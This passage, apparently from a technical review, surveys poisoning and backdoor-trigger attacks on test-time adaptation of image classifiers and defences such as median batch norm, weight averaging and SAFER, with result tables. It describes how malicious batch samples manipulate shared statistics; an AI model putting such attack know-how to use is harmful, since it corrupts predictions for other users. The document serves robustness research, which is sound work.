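|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.98 | 19.72 | 23.05 | 19.70 | 20.27 |
| DIA, predicted labels | 21.04 | 20.67 | 24.23 | 21.03 | 20.98 |
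| DIA, true labels | 34.11 | 33.62 | 36.80 | 33.50 | 34.39 |
| FCA, current weights known | 38.87 | 37.95 | 40.15 | 37.33 | 38.37 |
| FCA, only source weights known | 36.03 | 35.98 | 37.41 | 34.83 | 36.29 |

On this dataset, FCA nearly doubled the error of every method and did more damage than DIA with true labels. On the other benchmarks, the two attacks were about equally strong. FCA raised SAR's error from 49.4% to 62.1% on CIFAR-100-C and from 43.4% to 50.2% on ImageNet-C. Rifat and colleagues suspect that neural collapse describes the features less well when there are more classes.

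The first column is the most informative. A model that only recomputes its statistics has no parameter update to attack, yet it lost 18.9 points, compared with 17.6 for SAR and 18.1 for SoTTA. On CIFAR-100-C, SAR lost slightly more than this model did. The damage therefore came mostly through the shared statistics, so the sharpness-aware step could do little to prevent it.

SoTTA's result needs more caution because it conflicts with earlier findings. Gong and colleagues had reported that SoTTA lost nothing under DIA, and Park and colleagues found it much more robust than recomputed statistics, even though their attacker could change pixels almost without limit. In Rifat and colleagues' test, the same attack with a much smaller budget harmed SoTTA as much as it harmed a method with no defence. The most likely explanation is that their version of SoTTA normalised with the attacked batch's own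 statistics instead of moving averages, since they describe the method only as sample filtering with sharpness-aware minimisation. If so, the 38.37% is evidence against those two components, but it may overstate the vulnerability of SoTTA as published.

### The grey-box results

FCA's effect on CIFAR-10-C fell by two to three points when the attacker knew only the source weights. This attacker could still see the benign images in the batch, which made the attack considerably easier than in Su and colleagues' setting.

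Even this small loss is hard to interpret. A model that only recomputes its statistics never changes its weights, so an attacker who knows the source weights also knows the current ones. Its error should have been the same in both settings, but it fell from 38.87% to 36.03%. Something other than outdated weights must have differed between the two experiments, and that difference may explain much of the drop in the other columns.

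The table's grey-box error of 69.91% for SAR on CIFAR-100-C is almost certainly a misprint. The stronger attacker reached only 62.12%, three of the other four methods are close to 60%, and Rifat and colleagues describe the grey-box attack as about two points weaker. Changing one digit gives 59.91%, which is consistent with all of this, so the printed figure shouldn't count as evidence that SAR is especially fragile.

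### Why the filter and the sharpness-aware step miss malicious samples

SAR assumes that harmful images can be recognised by an uncertain prediction or a large gradient. Rifat and colleagues measured prediction entropy and gradient norm on CIFAR-10-C. The gradient norms of malicious and benign images largely overlapped, and many malicious images had small gradients. The two groups also had similar entropy distributions, and most malicious images had low entropy. An entropy filter keeps such images, and a step designed to limit the effect of large gradients does not single them out.

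Park and colleagues had seen the same pattern with DIA, but they did not simulate the parameter update. FCA does, so the pattern is not just a result of omitting that step.

The two observations are partly linked, because the entropy gradient approaches zero as a model becomes certain. An attack that makes the model confident about the malicious images therefore gets past both safeguards.

Small gradients alone don't show that sharpness-aware updates are useless. The gradients were small because the attack could work through the statistics and hardly needed the weights. The experiments by Su and colleagues are the fairer test, because there the attack could do harm only through the weights. SAR's results in those experiments ranged from very good on CIFAR-10-C to poor on CIFAR-100-C.

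### Replacing the mean with the median

If the statistics are the main weakness, the direct remedy is to make them harder to move. Median batch norm (MedBN), which Park and colleagues proposed, changes one step of batch norm and needs no retraining:

η = median of the channel's activations

ρ² = mean of (x − η)² over the same activations

The layer then uses η and ρ² in place of the mean and variance. The median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of all the values.

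In the example used earlier, benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker supplies 20% of the batch, all with activations of 5. The batch mean moves to 1, but the median moves only to 0.32. If the attacker raises the activations to 50, the mean moves to 10 and the median stays at 0.32.

The median keeps the benign activations centred, but an attacker can still shrink the differences between them because ρ², which measures the spread, remains an average. With malicious activations of 5, ρ is 2.3, and a benign activation of 1 becomes 0.30 instead of 1. With malicious activations of 50, ρ is 22, and the gap between benign activations of 1 and −1 shrinks from 2 to 0.09. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended well but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

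The table adds MedBN to the tests of SAR and SoTTA under DIA described earlier. In those tests, 20% of each attacked batch was malicious on the CIFAR sets and 10% on ImageNet-C. The attacker also knew about MedBN.

| Benchmark | Measure | SAR | SAR with MedBN | SoTTA | SoTTA with MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Targeted success, % | 77.4 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Targeted success, % | 81.6 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
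| ImageNet-C | Targeted success, % | 64.5 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Error on benign images, % | 27.6 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Error on benign images, % | 56.4 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Error on benign images, % | 77.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 64.2 |

MedBN gave SAR most of the protection it had lacked and also improved SoTTA. Without an attack, it slightly increased error on the CIFAR sets. For a model that only recomputed its statistics, error rose from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The increase was larger on ImageNet-C, from 66.6% to 69.6%.

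MedBN's protection also weakened as the attacker's share grew. With 80 malicious samples in 200, the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 38.3% of trials with MedBN, compared with 99.5% without it. Attacking every batch did more cumulative harm, and SAR's error on benign CIFAR-10-C images was 31.3% with ordinary batch norm and 24.3% with MedBN.

Park and colleagues included an adaptive attack designed to align the median of the malicious activations with that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN, it succeeded in 7.5% of trials, while the standard attack succeeded in 18.4%. The adaptive attack is therefore a poor test of the defence, because an attacker would use the standard one instead.

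Rifat and colleagues found a more serious weakness in MedBN. A small change to an activation leaves the median unchanged unless that activation is the middle value, so an attack optimised through MedBN gets little gradient information. They suspected that MedBN mainly made attacks harder to compute, not less harmful. To check, they prepared malicious images on a network with ordinary batch norm and submitted them to one with MedBN. They describe MedBN as still largely ineffective against these images on CIFAR-10-C.

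The result weakens the evidence that MedBN defends well against attacks that degrade every benign prediction. FCA has no chosen victim or label, so the result is less informative about targeted attacks, where MedBN's gains were far larger. The unprotected spread may partly explain this difference. Squeezing every benign activation is a crude attack, but it is enough for an attacker who only wants errors.

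Other adjustments to the statistics also had limited effect. Giving the training-time statistics a weight of 0.8 reduced SAR's error under FCA only from 37.3% to 35.0%. Using an adversarially trained source model worked much better. On CIFAR-10-C, FCA then raised SAR's error from 17.9% to only 19.8%, or to 21.6% when the attack used a different kind of perturbation from the one in training. The loss of accuracy on benign images depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100-C, SAR's benign error was 41.5% with the adversarially trained model and 30.9% with the standard one.

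### Networks without batch norm

These results may not be a fair test of SAR, which Niu and colleagues designed for networks with group norm or layer norm. Park and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Rifat and colleagues all tested it on networks with batch norm, including MobileNet-v2, the extra architecture that Rifat's group tried. On a group-norm network, FCA would lose the route that did most of its damage and could attack only through the parameter update.

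*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* reports the only attack in these studies on networks without batch norm. It targets TTT, the method that learns from rotated images. Following TTT's original design, Cong and colleagues replaced batch norm with group norm in the ResNets. Before adaptation, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 61.9% of heavily blurred images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 malicious images and 27.0% after 100.

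The paper's introduction also reports a fall of 34.37 points for TTT after ten malicious images, but this figure is the DUA result described earlier, from a network with batch norm.

Dropping batch norm therefore doesn't make an adapting model safe. It is unclear how far the TTT result carries over to SAR, because TTT updates the whole feature extractor, while SAR updates only some of the affine parameters. TTT also lacks SAR's filter, reset and sharpness-aware step. Cong and colleagues considered TTT the easiest of their four targets because it changes so many parameters. When malicious and benign images arrived in equal numbers, TTT's accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.4% to 88.5%.

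The test by Su and colleagues is the closest substitute for a direct test of SAR with group norm, because separating the batches removed most of the advantage that batch norm gives an attacker. If a group-norm network behaved similarly, SAR would withstand a modest share of malicious images on an easy dataset but lose much of its benefit when half the stream is malicious. It might also do worse, because SAR on a group-norm ResNet already fell below the unadapted model on some corruptions without an attacker, so an attacker might need to do little to make it fail.

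## 2026: targeted attacks on adapting models and defences wrapped around them

Before 2026, most attacks on adapting models raised the error on everyone's images. An operator might notice this even without labels, for example because one class suddenly appears far too often. In May 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen published an attack that is harder to notice. It changes the predictions only for images that carry a particular mark, called a trigger, while the overall mix of predictions looks normal. They tested it on both RPL and SAR.

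### A trigger on somebody else's image

Triggers come from research on backdoors, in which an attacker corrupts training so that the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a chosen pattern. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) had already shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor through unlabelled adaptation data. On the standard Office dataset, one kind of trigger worked in 81.6% of cases against one adaptation algorithm and 57.6% against another.

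In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the malicious samples must be in the same batch as the marked image. The attacker can't see or change what the victim submits, so the trigger must already be in the image. It could be a sticker on an object the victim photographs, or a faint pattern in a file the victim got from the attacker.

The attack works through the shared batch-norm statistics. The attacker perturbs their own images so that the recomputed mean and variance push marked images towards the target class but have little effect on unmarked ones. The attacker prepares these perturbations in advance on the source model, using simulated batches of their own images, without knowing which adaptation method the service runs.

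The attack's two goals, success and stealth, conflict. Their gradients pointed in partly opposite directions in 99.9% of optimisation steps. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 87.4% of cases when it was optimised for success alone and in 37.7% when the two goals were simply added together. The final version, which prioritises success, succeeded in 91.0% of cases.

The attack's stealth depends on how it is measured. The mix of predicted classes stayed much closer to normal than under the Feature Collapse Attack. However, Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how much the attack changed the consistency of predictions when images were randomly altered, and here the final version scored 20.2, no better than the 20.1 of the version that ignored stealth. An operator who monitored this consistency might have a better chance of noticing the attack. None of the stealth measures uses labels, so they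 don't show how many unmarked images the model got wrong.

### Success against TENT, RPL and SAR

In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The trigger appeared on 5% of the images, and the service updated its model before predicting. All the networks used batch norm, not the layers that SAR was designed for.

The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for two triggers, a faint wave pattern across the whole image and small patches in its four corners. The CIFAR figures are averages over all five severities, and the ImageNet-C figures are for severity 3.

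| Benchmark | Trigger | TENT | RPL | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wave | 89.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patches | 79.3 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wave | 66.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patches | 88.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Wave | 96.8 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-C | Patches | 92.3 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 92.3 |

Neither remedy helped. On both CIFAR sets, RPL was more vulnerable than TENT, and SAR was more vulnerable still. On CIFAR-10-C, this order held for each of the 15 corruptions with both triggers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet-C, the three methods were almost equally vulnerable. The gap was widest for a nearly invisible trigger that slightly warps the image, which succeeded in 80.8% of cases against TENT and 99.7% against SAR.

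RPL's ranking depends on the network, though. The CIFAR results in the table come from a ResNet-32. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, the wave trigger succeeded in 63.2% of cases against RPL, compared with 72.7% against TENT and 76.1% against SAR. RPL did better than TENT in three of the four CIFAR tests on this larger network. SAR remained the most vulnerable of the table's four methods in all four tests.

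The success rates also depend on the attacker controlling a large share of the batch. Average success fell to about 60% when that share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it was usually close to 10%. Heavier corruption made the attack easier, as it did for DIA. On CIFAR-100-C, the wave trigger's success against SAR rose from 71.0% at the lowest severity to 88.6% at the highest.

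### Why the stabilised methods did no better

Nguyen and Nguyen showed that their malicious samples had lower entropy than benign ones, so SAR's filter keeps them. This explains why the filter doesn't stop the attack, but not why SAR did worse than TENT, which has no filter. They don't explain that difference.

One possibility is that SAR stays closer to the source model, because it skips some images, freezes some layers and sometimes resets. RPL may also change the weights less, since its loss gives smaller gradients than ordinary cross-entropy on the same pseudo-labels. The attacker prepares the images on the source weights, so a method that changes those weights less should be easier to attack. Wu and colleagues had seen the same effect with DIA, which succeeded less often when the model took larger steps.

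A model that only recomputes its statistics would test this idea, because its weights never change. If the idea is right, such a model should be at least as vulnerable as SAR, but the published comparison doesn't include one. EATA fits the explanation less well. It also skips uncertain images, but it was about as vulnerable as TENT on CIFAR-10-C with the ResNet-32 and much less vulnerable with the ResNet-50.

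Filtering could also give the attacker a larger share of the update. If a batch has 100 malicious and 100 benign images and the filter removes 40 uncertain benign ones, the malicious share rises from 50% to 62.5%. RPL has a similar effect because it gives less weight to uncertain pseudo-labels. This is probably the weaker explanation, since the attacker optimised the images for their effect on the batch statistics and did not simulate a parameter update.

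Two other defences reduced the attack's success rate without stopping it. MedBN lowered the rate against SAR from 95.9% to 84.4% with the wave trigger. A tool that tries to remove triggers from images before classification lowered the rate against SAR from 93.3% to about 66% with the patches.

### Averaging the weights over time

CoTTA did best against this attack. The weights θ̄ of its slow teacher follow those of the student, θ, by the rule

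θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.99, one harmful update moves the teacher only 1% of the way to the student's new weights. But if the student stays at those weights for 100 steps, the teacher covers 63% of the distance.

Against CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 13.6% of cases with the wave trigger and 13.0% with the patches. When Nguyen and Nguyen also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, the success rates rose to 41.4% and 41.6%. They suggest that such images produce consistent gradients, which build up in the averaged weights instead of cancelling out. They had not optimised the attack against weight averaging, so an attacker who did could probably succeed more often.

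It isn't certain that weight averaging caused the initial drop. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an image when the source model is unsure about it. These copies may explain part of the drop, because averaging the weights doesn't protect the batch-norm statistics, which are this attack's main route. The attack's partial recovery fits this explanation, since images that already include blurring and cropping should be harder to disrupt with further alterations.

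Evidence from an attack on the parameters is more favourable to averaging. In the grey-box experiments by Su and colleagues, CoTTA and another averaging method, ROID, both held up well on the CIFAR sets. ROID mixes some of the source model's weights back in at each step, which limits how far it can drift. With the malicious batches spread evenly through the stream, the two new attacks raised ROID's error by at most 3.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, the simpler attack that had done CoTTA the most harm raised ROID's error from 53.4% to 59.9%.

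An attacker may not need to alter pixels. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) tested an attacker who keeps resubmitting images the model has already misclassified. The model uses its wrong prediction as a label and becomes more certain of it each time. The attacker needs to know the true labels of their own images but nothing about the model.

Over 500 rounds on CIFAR-10-C, this raised CoTTA's average error per class from 31.1% to 34.2%, and RoTTA's from 44.9% to 58.7%. Both methods average their weights, but one difference, according to Hoang and colleagues, is that CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from the slow teacher and RoTTA from the faster student. In their tests on a simpler method, teacher labels were also safer, and slower averaging reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

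Su and colleagues had found that training on altered copies was the most effective safeguard against confident malicious samples. In these experiments it made the attack worse, because the altered copies of a misclassified image spread the wrong label to similar images. Altering an image can disrupt a carefully made pattern but can't correct an ordinary mistake by the model. Hoang and colleagues did not test RPL or SAR.

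### Poisoning through a shared federated model

In federated learning, many devices train their own copies of a model on local data, and a server combines their changes into a shared model. If the devices also adapt at test time, one malicious device can harm users who never share a batch with it. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten devices, five of them malicious. The attacker perturbed half the images in each of the malicious devices' batches.

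The study covers only TENT and CoTTA, so it provides no direct evidence about RPL or SAR. When the server simply averaged the devices' changes on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on the benign devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% with TENT and from 81.6% to 74.8% with CoTTA. Iftee and colleagues attribute CoTTA's larger drop to the greater number of parameters it updates.

Their control experiment casts doubt on that explanation. With CoTTA, accuracy on the benign devices still fell from 81.8% to 78.5% when the devices shared nothing. The malicious devices couldn't affect them in that setting, so some other difference between the runs must have caused the drop. Subtracting it leaves a loss of about 3.5 points for CoTTA, close to TENT's 3.1. The study is therefore weak evidence that weight averaging makes poisoning worse, and it doesn't show that averaging helps either.

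### SAFER: pooling several views of an image

SAFER, which Koziak and Guo published in June 2026, changes the predictions that go into the adaptation loss but not the loss itself, so it can be added to an existing method such as TENT.

SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each incoming image. It blurs each copy or applies another filter that removes fine detail, where much of an attacker's pattern is likely to be. It may also make other changes, such as rotating the copy or shifting its contrast. The network then processes five views of the image, the original and the four copies.

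SAFER then measures how well each view agrees with the others. Let r(v) be the average correlation between the features of view v and those of the other four views, computed over the batch. SAFER sets any negative r(v) to zero, discards the view with the lowest value and weights the rest in proportion:

w(v) = r(v) / Σ r(u), summed over the remaining views u

Suppose the original has r = 0.2 and the copies have 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. SAFER discards the original and gives the copies weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. If the model assigns "horse" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 on the copies, the pooled probability is 0.66. If it assigns "horse" 0.05 on the attacked original, a plain average of all five views would be 0.53. TENT then minimises the entropy of the pooled prediction, so a single corrupted view has less influence on the answer and the update.

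SAFER uses the same weights for every image in a batch, which limits what it can detect. The random alterations differ from image to image, so the first copy of one image may be blurred and rotated while the first copy of another has had its contrast changed. SAFER can detect that the originals as a group disagree with the altered copies, but it can't discard the worst copy of a single image. When only a few images in a batch are malicious, the benign ones largely determine the weights, and SAFER may keep the malicious originals.

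The tests used the surrogate-model evasion attack described earlier, with its budget of 8/255. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over each dataset's domains when none or all of the images are perturbed.

| Method | PACS, clean | PACS, attacked | VLCS, clean | VLCS, attacked | OfficeHome, clean | OfficeHome, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 85.3 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 25.1 | 63.2 | 9.5 |
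| TENT with SAFER | 84.5 | 79.5 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| Pseudo-labels with SAFER | 83.2 | 78.3 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 37.8 |
| Adversarially trained, no adaptation | 58.1 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 37.9 |

At least with TENT, these gains are large and the loss of clean accuracy is modest. Under attack, TENT with SAFER also beat the adversarially trained source model by 10 to 22 points. MedBN did not help in this setting, which is unsurprising because a median offers little protection when every image is malicious.

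Most of the gain doesn't depend on SAFER's weighting scheme. In a separate comparison on PACS, JPEG compression raised TENT's accuracy under attack from 27.8% to 75.8%. Averaging SAFER's five views equally gave 76.8%, weighting them by agreement gave 78.4%, and also discarding the worst view gave 79.8%. JPEG compression had failed against TePA, but that attack had a budget four times as large and targeted a different adaptation method.

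SAFER also makes each step slower. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of views, so the standard version needs about five times as much as TENT. Using two altered copies instead of four reduces this to about three times as much and keeps most of the gain in robustness.

A variant called SAFER-A puts more weight on the original when it agrees with the copies. With TENT on PACS, it raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.8% but lowered accuracy under attack from 79.5% to 63.8%.

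Koziak and Guo combined SAFER with TENT, plain pseudo-labels and a method called TSD, but not with SAR or RPL. They also did not measure accuracy separately on the benign images in a partly attacked stream, so the results give only indirect evidence about poisoning. With half of the images perturbed, TENT's accuracy on PACS was 53.1%, which was 3.5 points below the midpoint between its clean and fully attacked results. For TENT with SAFER, the shortfall was 1.4 points. This could mean SAFER reduces the harm that malicious images do to benign ones, but the figures don't show which images caused the shortfall.

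### SAFER against an attacker who knows about it

SAFER remained accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger attack that still used only the surrogate. On the art paintings in PACS, its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 73.1% under the usual attack. Accuracy stayed above 65% when the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255.

Koziak and Guo then tried an adaptive attack, which averages its gradient over SAFER's random alterations so that the perturbation still works after them. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% when the attack used one random sample per step, and to 6% or 7% when it used eight, which is only slightly better than TENT without SAFER. Weighting the views equally gave almost the same results, so the reliability weights provided no extra protection.

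The size of the drop is less clear than the final accuracy. Koziak and Guo say accuracy started at 80% to 84%, but their tables put SAFER's accuracy on attacked art paintings at about 73%. The higher figures match the results for clean images. The adaptive attack also targeted the deployed SAFER model directly, while the earlier attacks used only a surrogate. Some of the drop may therefore come from better access to the model rather than knowledge of the defence. Testing an adaptive attack prepared on the surrogate would separate these two effects.
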